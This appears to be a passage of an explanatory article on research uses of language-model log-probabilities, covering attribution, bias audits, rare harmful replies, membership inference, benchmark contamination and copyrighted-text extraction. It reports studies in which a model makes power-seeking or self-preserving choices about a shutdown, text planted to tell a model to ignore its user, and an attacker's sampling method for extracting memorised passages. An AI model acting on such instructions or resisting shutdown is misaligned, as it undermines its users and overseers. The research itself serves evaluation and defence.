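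Within each model family, every increase in size made surprisal less useful for predicting reading times on both datasets. The larger models predicted adjectives and nouns, especially names, too well, so their surprisal underestimated how long people spent on these words. Oh and Schuler suggest that large models have memorised facts and phrases from far more text than any person reads.

Their own data complicate the explanation, because OPT models predicted reading times better than GPT-2 models of similar size despite having seen roughly twelve times as much text. In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best...*, Oh and Schuler (2023) varied model size and training data separately. Most models of current design predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training and became less humanlike after that. In a set of smaller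 models, predictions improved as perplexity fell to a tipping point, then got worse as it fell further. This could reconcile the earlier and later studies, which may have tested models on opposite sides of that point.

Surprisal research needs prompt log-probabilities more than almost any other use. A model can score all 10,245 tokens in the ten stories in a few passes. Estimating the probability of one token by sampling takes 9,900 samples if that probability is 0.01 and the relative error is 10%, so the stories would take about 100 million samples if every token were that likely. But if small, lightly trained models predict human reading best, psychologists lose little when a company withholds log-probabilities for its largest models, because they can run better-suited open-weight models themselves.

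## Explaining answers and estimating rare behaviour

When an assistant gives a wrong answer based on ten retrieved documents, its developer may want to know which sentence led to the mistake. The developer can remove a sentence from the prompt, keep the answer fixed, and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. This method, called perturbation attribution, does not require access to the model's internals.

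Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.90 with the full prompt and 0.60 without a certain sentence. The log-probability falls from -0.11 to -0.51, so the sentence clearly matters. This effect is usually hard to see from text output alone. At a temperature of 0, the model gives the same answer to both prompts, because 0.60 is still higher than any other token's probability. At a temperature of 1, with one reply to each prompt, the answer appears only with the full prompt 36% of the time (0.90 × 0.40) and only with the shortened prompt 6% of the time. It takes about 15 replies to each prompt for the difference in how often the answer appears to reach twice its standard error, and about 900 if the probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.87.

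### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish between text that supports a statement and text that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a sentence, nothing in the documents supports its answer, but the misread sentence still caused it. ContextCite looks for causes, in four steps:

1. The model answers the question using all the documents, and a program splits the documents into sentences.
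2. The program makes 32 altered versions of the documents, keeping or dropping each sentence at random with equal probability.
3. For each version, it calculates the probability that the model gives to the original answer. The model doesn't write a new one.
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts this probability from which sentences are present. A sentence's weight in the formula is its score.

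Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the formula predicts the log-odds instead:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose only two sentences matter, and the answer has a probability of 0.90 with both, 0.60 without the first and 0.80 without the second. The log-odds are 2.20, 0.41 and 1.39, so the weight is 1.79 for the first sentence and 0.81 for the second. With neither sentence, the formula predicts log-odds of about -0.4, or a probability of 0.40. If the model's real probability is close to 0.40, the formula describes its behaviour well.

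One example in the ContextCite paper has 98 sentences. Removing them one at a time would take 98 runs, and ordinary regression would need at least as many. ContextCite needs only 32 because it uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. This works because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative, including text similarity and two methods that need access to the model's internals. The one that uses attention weights came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

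ContextCite can also find planted instructions, such as a sentence on a web page that tells the model to ignore the user. It gave the planted text the highest score in 90% of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% of 22 computer-optimised ones, and 90 of 91 attacks on Llama 3 8B. It mostly failed when the attack had only partly changed the answer.

Repeated information is a harder problem. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear formula fails when many sentences contain the same information, because the answer changes only if all of them are removed. If ten sentences state the same fact, a random version drops all ten with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so 32 versions have about a 3% chance of including one that does. Without such a version, all ten sentences could get scores near zero.

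Two other failures come from keeping the answer fixed. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the birth date from the documents hardly changes the second sentence's probability. If the model already learned a fact in training, a document that states the fact may get a low score even though it supports the answer.

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) also warns that such methods can fail when parts of the context interact. It offers an algorithm with a guaranteed bound on its error, and the number of runs needed depends on the error allowed, not the length of the context. But the algorithm estimates the effect of removing one piece at a time, which is zero for each of the ten repeated sentences.

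ContextCite scores a fixed answer, so it needs prompt log-probabilities, unless the answer is a single label that appears in the top-k log-probabilities. Step 3 uses only the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, so ContextCite does not need the model's full logits, although *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) claims that it does. For documents of 3,000 tokens, the 32 runs process about 48,000 input tokens, which would cost about 10 cents at $2 per million. The same runs can explain every statement in the answer.

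### Attribution from text alone

A user with text-only access can have the model write a new answer to each altered prompt and measure how closely it resembles the original answer. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) compared several measures of resemblance with log-probabilities. Explanations based on log-probabilities scored best on every measure used to judge them. The closest substitute was BERTScore, which uses a small language model to compare the meanings of two texts.

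When 88 machine-learning practitioners compared the explanations, however, they preferred those based on BERTScore and judged them more faithful to the model. The researchers conclude that explanations may sometimes be just as good with text-only access. But they point out that the study measured people's perceptions, and the summaries came from a model with only 306 million parameters. BERTScore probably works better for summaries than for one-word answers, since a small shift in probabilities is likely to change some word in a long text.

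Using the same measure to generate explanations and to evaluate them can also bias the test. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore uses one common similarity measure only for evaluation. Log-probabilities are hard to avoid even in evaluation. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) lists the fall in log-probability among the existing tests for attribution methods.

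### Bias audits

An auditor can use the same idea to look for discrimination, by changing only a person's race or name in a prompt. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) did this with Claude 2.0, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions where "yes" is good for the person, such as whether to approve a loan or offer an accountant a job. Combining these with nine ages, three genders and five racial groups gave 9,450 prompts. A second set of prompts still stated the person's age but used a name instead of stating race and gender.

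For each prompt, the researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and calculated

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

A group's discrimination score is the average difference between its value and the value for a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1.0 would raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, or from 0.95 to 0.98. At a temperature of 0, the second change would not change the text. This matters because the researchers had asked for decisions that lean towards "yes".

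Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompt gave only a name, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal, or telling it to ignore demographic details, reduced the average score to about 0.15. Its decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones.

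Audits can also use generated text, especially if the question calls for a number, such as how much to offer for a car. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024) used 42 prompt templates to ask models including GPT-4 for advice about named people. Unlike Tamkin and colleagues, they found that the advice disadvantaged women and racial minorities, and names associated with Black women fared worst. The models, tasks and names all differed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

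Log-probabilities remove sampling noise, but an audit can still go wrong in its design. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication, covering hiring, lending and medical triage, in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them mattered about as much as their names. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, collected 60,000 answers from each model and found that the order of two names affected the choice more than gender, age or race did. (Their tables disagree about which models they tested, so the exact figures need caution.)

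### Behaviour too rare to sample

If a harmful reply has a probability of one in ten million, a tester would need about ten million samples to expect to see it once. With prompt log-probabilities, the tester can get the reply's natural log-probability, -16.1, in a single pass. Such rare replies matter because a popular model may answer billions of queries a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict what will happen at a larger scale. They call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest values, so they forecast the highest value among *n* queries by testing a much smaller number. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, their method assumes that for large *n*

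$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* and *α* are constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. The researchers estimate the constants from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 100,000. The first two rows of the table come from this test, and the others are forecasts:

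| Number of queries | −ln *Q* | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | 8.0 | about 1 in 3,000 |

In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous substances. The researchers measured the probability that two Claude models and their base versions would give one specific harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

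The average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make an unsafe model look safe.

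A behaviour that is unlikely on any single query can become likely over many queries. If each of 100,000 independent queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

The main weakness of these measurements is that they cover only one wording of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counting those that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. But the test required at least a million replies, and 100 samples per query will usually miss a behaviour that occurs in one reply in 10,000.

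Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it, for example, whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would make a power-seeking or self-preserving choice were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers warn that such choices may not reflect what the model does in open-ended situations. They also assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries, which may not hold if attackers adapt.

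Other methods estimate the total probability of harmful replies to one query, whatever their wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a second model that produces such replies more often, then weights each reply by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. A harmful reply with probability 0.00000001 under the original model and 0.01 under the second counts as one millionth of a harmful reply. The weighting again requires prompt log-probabilities from the original model.

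*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and devotes more of the computing budget to partly written replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event. In principle, this could work through a text-only API that lets users continue a partial reply.

### Behaviour and mechanism

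ContextCite can show that an answer depends on a sentence, but not how the model used that sentence. The model might have copied a name from it, combined it with another fact, or used it to recall something from training, and all three could produce the same fall in log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of this kind don't fully describe how a model makes its predictions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes black-box audits in general as agnostic to a system's inner workings.

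The bias scores likewise don't show why Claude has these preferences. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the preferences came from the people who rated Claude's answers in training, or from training against racism and sexism that generalised too far, and the output probabilities fit both explanations.

To explain how a model produces an answer, researchers need to read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and change them to see how the output responds. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches for rare failures by sampling activations directly, and describes another method that alters activations to make a model produce harmful replies more often. Researchers can use log-probabilities to measure how much such a change affects an answer, but an API that returns only log-probabilities doesn't let them make the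 change.

Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, either. Attention weights measure how strongly the model's layers connect one token to another, but on Phi-3-mini they poorly predicted which sentences affected the answer.

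## Checking what a model was trained on

Developers of large models rarely publish a full list of their training data. A novelist may want to know whether a model was trained on her book. A researcher may want to know whether it was trained on the questions of a benchmark, because a model can score well by remembering the answers. Researchers call the task of determining whether a text was in the training data membership inference. A text in the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member.

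Training raises the probability a model gives to the text in its training data, so members should get higher probabilities than comparable non-members. The simplest test uses the loss, which is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

If the model's loss on a text is below some threshold, the tester guesses that the text was in the training data. The test requires prompt log-probabilities, which outsiders often can't get from commercial models.

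### Scores for a single text

A text can have a low loss because it is easy to predict, even if the model never saw it. One correction subtracts the loss that a second model, the reference model, gives to the same text:

$$L(x; M) - L(x; M_{\text{ref}})$$

If the tested model has a loss of 2.1 and the reference model 2.6, the score is -0.5, and the tested model predicts the text better than the text's difficulty would explain. The reference model should have trained on similar data that didn't include the text. Duan, Suri and colleagues point out in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that this is hard to arrange because developers tend to collect the same web pages. Another correction divides the loss by the text's compressed size, and a third compares the loss with the loss on slightly altered versions of the text.

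Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score called Min-K% Prob that needs no second model. They assumed that an unseen text usually contains a few words the model finds very surprising, while a text from the training data contains fewer. Their score therefore averages only the *E* tokens that make up the least likely *k*% of the text:

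$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{x_i \in \text{lowest } k\%} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Take the sentence "The museum opened in 1987 in a former cannery." and suppose that each word and the full stop is one token. The table gives invented log-probabilities from a model that never saw the sentence and from one that did:

| Token | Unseen | Seen |
|---|---|---|
| The | -2.0 | -2.0 |
| museum | -3.0 | -3.0 |
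| opened | -2.5 | -2.0 |
| in | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| 1987 | -4.5 | -2.5 |
| in | -1.5 | -1.5 |
| a | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| former | -1.5 | -1.0 |
| cannery | -7.5 | -3.5 |
| . | -0.5 | -0.5 |

With *k* at 20, the value Shi and colleagues used, the score is the average log-probability of the two least likely of the ten tokens. For the first model these are "cannery" and "1987", and the score is -6.0. For the second they are "cannery" and "museum", and the score is -3.25. The loss differs much less, at 2.4 and 1.7. But a larger gap doesn't necessarily make a better test, because an average of two tokens also varies more from one text to the next.

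An unseen sentence made up entirely of common words has no surprising tokens, so Min-K% tends to classify it as a member, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024). A variant called Min-K%++ tries to correct for this by normalising each token's log-probability before averaging the lowest *k*%:

$$\frac{\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here *μ*ᵢ is the average log-probability of all the tokens the model could write at that position, weighted by their probabilities, and *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the average is -0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.80. The second token has a log-probability of -2.14, so it scores about -2.1. At a position that is harder to predict, where the average is -2.14, a token with the same log-probability would score 0. This refinement requires access to the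 full vector of probabilities at every position.

Shi and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a benchmark they built from Wikipedia articles about events. It has 394 older articles as members and 394 articles about events from 2023 onwards as non-members, because a model released before then can't have been trained on them. Averaged over five models, the AUROC was 0.72 for Min-K% and 0.67 for plain perplexity. Longer texts and larger models made detection easier.

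They then looked for copyrighted books in the training data of a GPT-3 model. They set a threshold using passages from 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 books first published in 2023. Min-K% separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.88. They applied the threshold to passages from 100 books in Books3, a collection that contains copyrighted works. In nearly 90 of the books, the test flagged more than half of the passages.

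Min-K% doesn't always beat perplexity, a simpler score. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) compared scores on five open-weight models. On the shortest texts, perplexity and Min-K% were practically tied, with average AUROCs of 0.622 and 0.623, while Min-K%++ scored 0.594 and the reference method 0.527.

### How the choice of non-members inflates results

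The non-members in WikiMIA are all newer than the members. A model trained in 2022 assigns low probability to the names and topics of 2023, so a score can separate old articles from new ones without detecting membership. The book test has a similar problem, because its non-members were all new books and its members were old and famous enough for ChatGPT to have memorised them.

Duan and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used Pythia, a family of open-weight models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. Its creators had set aside part of the collection for testing, so there were members and non-members from the same sources and the same period. For a second test on Wikipedia articles, the researchers kept this set-up but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. These are the AUROCs for the 12-billion-parameter model:

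| Score | Non-members from the same period | Newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Comparison with altered versions | 0.520 | 0.626 |

Almost all of the apparent success came from the dates. The best score for this model on the Pile as a whole was 0.558. No score passed 0.6 on any kind of text except code, where the highest was 0.72.

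Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the weak signal. A large model is usually trained on each text about once, among billions of others, so a single text leaves little trace. Non-members also share wording with the training data. In the Wikipedia articles set aside for testing, an average of over 30% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data, compared with 13.9% in the newer articles.

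The scores can be too sensitive to small changes or not sensitive enough. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the tests classified the text as a non-member, often with more confidence than they did real non-members. Yet someone worried about a leaked document would hardly care about one changed word. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022), an earlier paper on machine learning in general, found that tests often made the opposite error, classifying non-members as members when they closely resembled a training example.

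### Stronger attacks and larger collections

These scores might do badly because they are crude, or because there is little to find. One of the strongest known methods is the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The tester trains many reference models in the same way as the tested model, each on a random half of a pool of texts. For any text, about half of the reference models have then seen it and half haven't. The tester works out how the loss on that text is distributed in each group, then compares how well the two distributions fit the tested model's loss ℓ:

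$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell \mid x \text{ in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid x \text{ not in the training data})}$$

Suppose the loss averages 2.5 in the models trained on the text and 2.6 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If both distributions are normal and the tested model's loss is 2.45, the likelihood ratio is about 2.7, which is only mild evidence that the model was trained on the text.

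In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to run this attack at scale. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and each trained on up to 50 million web texts. When a model saw every text once and the amount of text suited its size, as in ordinary training, the attack's highest AUROC was 0.699, against a model with 85 million parameters. Against the largest model, the AUROC was only 0.553.

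The attack worked better when models were trained on the same data repeatedly. Its AUROC was 0.744 on a small model trained twice on half the data, compared with 0.620 on one trained once on all of it. On another model, trained for ten passes, it reached 0.797. Texts that occur many times in the training data, such as famous books, should therefore be easier to detect than a blog post that occurs once.

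An average like the AUROC also doesn't show how accurate an attack is on the texts it rates most likely to be members, which matter most for an accusation. The LiRA paper argues for counting how many members an attack finds while wrongly flagging at most one non-member in a thousand. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members of one model's training data, and 287 of them weren't. They knew exactly how the model was trained and could train 128 others like it, which no outsider can do for a commercial model. They regard their results as an upper bound on what scores that need less compute could achieve in this setting.

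A weak signal can become clear when it is added up over many texts. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model was trained on a whole collection, such as a newspaper's archive. It compares the scores of the published texts with those of texts from the same source that the developer couldn't have had, such as unpublished drafts, and checks whether the two groups differ.

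If a score has an AUROC of 0.55 on single texts and follows a bell curve with the same spread for texts in the training data and texts outside it, the two groups' averages are 0.18 standard deviations apart. With 100 texts in each group, this gap is 1.3 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group, it is 4 times the standard error. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on language models only when the tester has multiple documents.

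### Whether a test can prove training

Pooling makes any difference between the groups clearer, including one unrelated to training. If the drafts are slightly less polished than the published articles, comparing 1,000 of each will produce what looks like strong evidence of training, even for a model trained on neither.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that to convince a judge, the owner of a text has to show that a membership inference test has a low false-positive rate. This means that the test would rarely accuse a developer who hadn't used the text. To measure that rate, the owner would have to know how the same model would behave if its developer had trained it without the text. Nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model many times would be far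 too expensive anyway.

Testers have tried to get around this by measuring false positives on other texts. Texts written after the model's training differ in date from the texts being tested, as the WikiMIA results show. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff date are more alike, but comparing them works only for a narrow period, and developers' stated cutoff dates aren't always accurate. The developer may also have collected the source of those texts years before the cutoff.

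A further problem with drafts, even those as polished as the published text, is that they can't reproduce how publishing a book changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that he could just as well have been Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have been trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages about Harry Potter.

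*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an addition to existing attacks that is meant to limit the expected share of flagged texts that were not in the training data. But any such guarantee presumably requires similar texts that are known not to have been in the training data, which the owner of the tested texts lacks for a commercial model.

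The objection doesn't apply if the owner prepares in advance. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article where only web crawlers are likely to read it. Such a planted string is called a canary. To test a model later, the site computes the loss on the real number and on alternatives it could have drawn. If the model never saw the real number, that number is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking. The chance that it lands among the *k* lowest losses out of a set of |*X*| numbers is therefore

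$$\text{false-positive rate} \le \frac{k}{|X|}$$

If the real number ranks fifth among 1,000, the false-positive rate is at most 0.5%. This calculation requires no retraining or knowledge of the training data, but it does require prompt log-probabilities. It also can't help an author whose book is already on the web without a canary.

### Testing for a benchmark's published order

The published order of a benchmark's questions can often serve as something close to a canary. The order usually doesn't matter, so a model that never saw the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. A model that trained on the file may do so, because it may have memorised which question follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to test for contamination, the presence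 of benchmark questions in the training data.

The tester joins all the questions into one long text in the published order and adds up its log-probabilities, then does the same for *m* random orders. If *c* of the shuffled versions are likelier than the published one, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{c + 1}{m + 1}$$

Suppose the model gives 2 of 99 shuffled versions of a benchmark a higher probability than the published order. The published order then ranks third out of 100. If the model hadn't seen the benchmark, the published order would have a 3% chance of ranking in the top three, like any random order, so the p-value is 0.03.

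With *m* shuffles, this simple version cannot give a p-value below 1/(*m* + 1), so strong evidence takes a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the benchmark into consecutive blocks and shuffle the questions only within each block. For each block, they take the log-probability of the published order and subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders. They then use a t-test, a standard statistical test, to check whether the average of these differences is distinguishable from zero.

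With 50 blocks, an average difference of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 2, the average is 2.1 times its standard error and the p-value is about 0.02. An average difference of 2 would be 7 times the standard error, with a p-value far below one in a million. Scoring one published and 51 shuffled versions of a benchmark with 1,000 questions of 100 tokens each would take 5.2 million input tokens, which would cost about $10 at $2 per million.

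To check the test, the researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text to which they had added ten benchmarks, most with around 1,000 questions. Each benchmark appeared between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every benchmark that appeared at least ten times and some that appeared only twice. One p-value was about 2 in 100 billion, which the simple version could have reached only with around 100 billion shuffles. The researchers then tested four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

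*MEGAVERSE* (2023) got a different result when it applied the test to multilingual benchmarks. At a significance level of 0.001, it found contamination in every model it tested except the base version of Google's Gemma. One of the benchmarks was XQuAD, which has several questions about each paragraph. If its published order keeps those questions together, a model could assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one without having seen it, because related questions make each other easier to predict. Oren and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the benchmarks before planting them.

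The test can also miss contamination, because it detects only memorised order. It would fail if the developer had shuffled the questions before training, or if the model had seen them one at a time on different websites. A high p-value therefore doesn't rule out contamination, but a low one is strong evidence of it if the published order was arbitrary.

### The chance of reproducing a passage

In a copyright dispute, whether a model can reproduce a book may matter more than whether it was trained on it. The usual test is to give the model the start of a passage and see whether it writes the rest word for word. At a temperature of 0, the result is either yes or no, and the model fails if even one token of the original passage ranks second instead of first.

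As with rare harmful replies, a tester can use prompt log-probabilities to calculate the exact chance that a model will reproduce a passage, without generating any text. The tester supplies the whole passage and adds up the log-probabilities of the part the model would have to write. If that part has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, the chance *p* that the model writes it at a temperature of 1 is 0.077, or one in 13. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so 29 attempts give a 90% chance. If each token has a probability of 0.90, the chance per attempt falls to one in 194, and the tester would need about 450 attempts for the same 90% chance.

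*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to books and found that memorisation varied widely between models and between books. Most of the models hadn't memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few famous ones almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel.

A high membership score doesn't mean a model will reproduce a text. Hayes and colleagues calculated the chance of reproduction for the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members. Even the easiest member to extract had only a one in 100,000 chance of being reproduced per attempt, so a 90% chance of success would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

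Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, explain why the risk that a model reproduces a passage can differ from how easily membership inference detects it. Reproduction depends on how likely the passage is under the model, while membership inference depends on how much training raised that likelihood. A famous speech can be easy to reproduce even if one particular copy of it made no difference to the model. Loss and Min-K% measure plain likelihood, so they track the risk of reproduction fairly well. Scores that correct for the difficulty of the text, such as the reference method, track it less well.

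Liu and colleagues also propose a worst-case measure of this risk, expressed in bits. A protected passage has *b* bits of protection if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ attempts, on average, to make the model write it, so ten bits means at least about 1,000 attempts.

An attacker who can change the API's settings may do better than the model's ordinary probabilities suggest. Suppose the next token of the passage ranks third and has a probability of only 0.02. The attacker can tell the API to choose among the top three tokens only and raise the temperature until all three are almost equally likely, which increases the chance to nearly a third. No setting can do better, because two tokens are always at least as likely as the third. For a token with rank *r*, the limit is therefore 1/*r*, and for a passage of *l* tokens it is

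$$p^* = \prod_{i=1}^{l} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

If 47 tokens of a 50-token passage rank first, two rank second and one ranks third, the limit is one in 12, or 3.6 bits. This limit is meant to overstate the danger, since a real attacker wouldn't know the ranks in advance and couldn't easily change the settings for each token.

Under this measure, a provider can reduce the risk by returning fewer top-token probabilities. The formula gives the limit of 1/*r* only to the *m* tokens whose probabilities the API returns, and uses the model's ordinary probability for the rest. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and passages from books. An attacker could extract 20% of the passages within about 4 billion attempts. Instruction tuning and further training against verbatim copying reduced this share to 0.4%, and limiting the API as well reduced it to 0.03%.

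The last step follows largely from how the formula treats tokens outside the list, and the researchers didn't attack a commercial API, so I would not read it as a measured benefit of withholding log-probabilities. Someone who wants to copy a passage needs the text, which every API returns, while an auditor needs the log-probabilities to find out how likely the passage was.

### Tests that need only text

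With text-only access, a tester could try to estimate the membership scores by sampling, but Min-K% uses only the least likely tokens of a text, and those take the most samples to estimate. For the model that hadn't seen the museum sentence, estimating the probability of "cannery" to within 10% would take about 180,000 samples.

DE-COP, a method that Duarte, Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, uses a multiple-choice quiz instead of a log-probability score. It gives the model a real passage from a book along with several paraphrases and asks it to pick the original. With three paraphrases, guessing would be right 25% of the time, so 40 correct answers out of 100 would be unlikely to come from luck. But the model could also pick correctly based on the author's style, or because it trained on a review that quoted the passage. The quiz therefore has the same weakness as the log-probability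 scores, because nobody knows how often a model that hadn't trained on the book would pass.

Owners who act before they publish can run a better-controlled test by watermarking their text. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a green and a red list, then words the text so that it contains more green tokens than chance would produce. A model trained on enough of this text develops a slight preference for green tokens, which the owner can detect by counting them in its output. Zhang and colleagues accept this as valid evidence and cite work that detected a watermark when only 5% of the training text carried it. But few owners supply close to 5% of a commercial model's training data, so the method seems more useful for detecting whether someone fine-tuned a smaller model on the text.

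The most persuasive text-only evidence is a model reproducing a passage word for word. If a short prompt makes it write 50 tokens of unpredictable text exactly, coincidence is practically ruled out, and Zhang and colleagues also count this as sound proof. It proves less about the source, because Liu and colleagues found that models could reproduce some passages from outside their training set, and a model can learn a famous paragraph from quotations without having seen the book. In 2026, researchers reported extracting long passages of books from commercial models, so this kind of evidence doesn't depend on log-probabilities.

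A failure to extract a passage is much harder to interpret. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.3%, and a service with millions of users could still reproduce the passage every day. The provider may also have a filter that stops the model when its output matches a protected text. The passage would then never appear even if the model had memorised it, but prompt log-probabilities would still show the probability the model assigns to it.

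## Checking which model an API is serving

An audit of a model's calibration, biases or training data applies only to the model that was tested. A provider can later change or replace that model and keep the name. It might fine-tune the model, add hidden instructions to every prompt, or quantise it, which means storing each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that Together announced the switch publicly but redirected the requests silently.

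Faults can change a model's answers too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) reports that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. A researcher who repeats an experiment after such a change may get a different result and never learn why. Companies that resell access to models also have a motive to cheat, because they can charge for an expensive model and run a cheap one.

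A user can check whether a service has changed since last month by comparing its current answers with the ones it gave then. Checking whether it serves the model it advertises requires a trustworthy reference, such as downloaded weights or the developer's own API.

### Tracking log-probabilities over time

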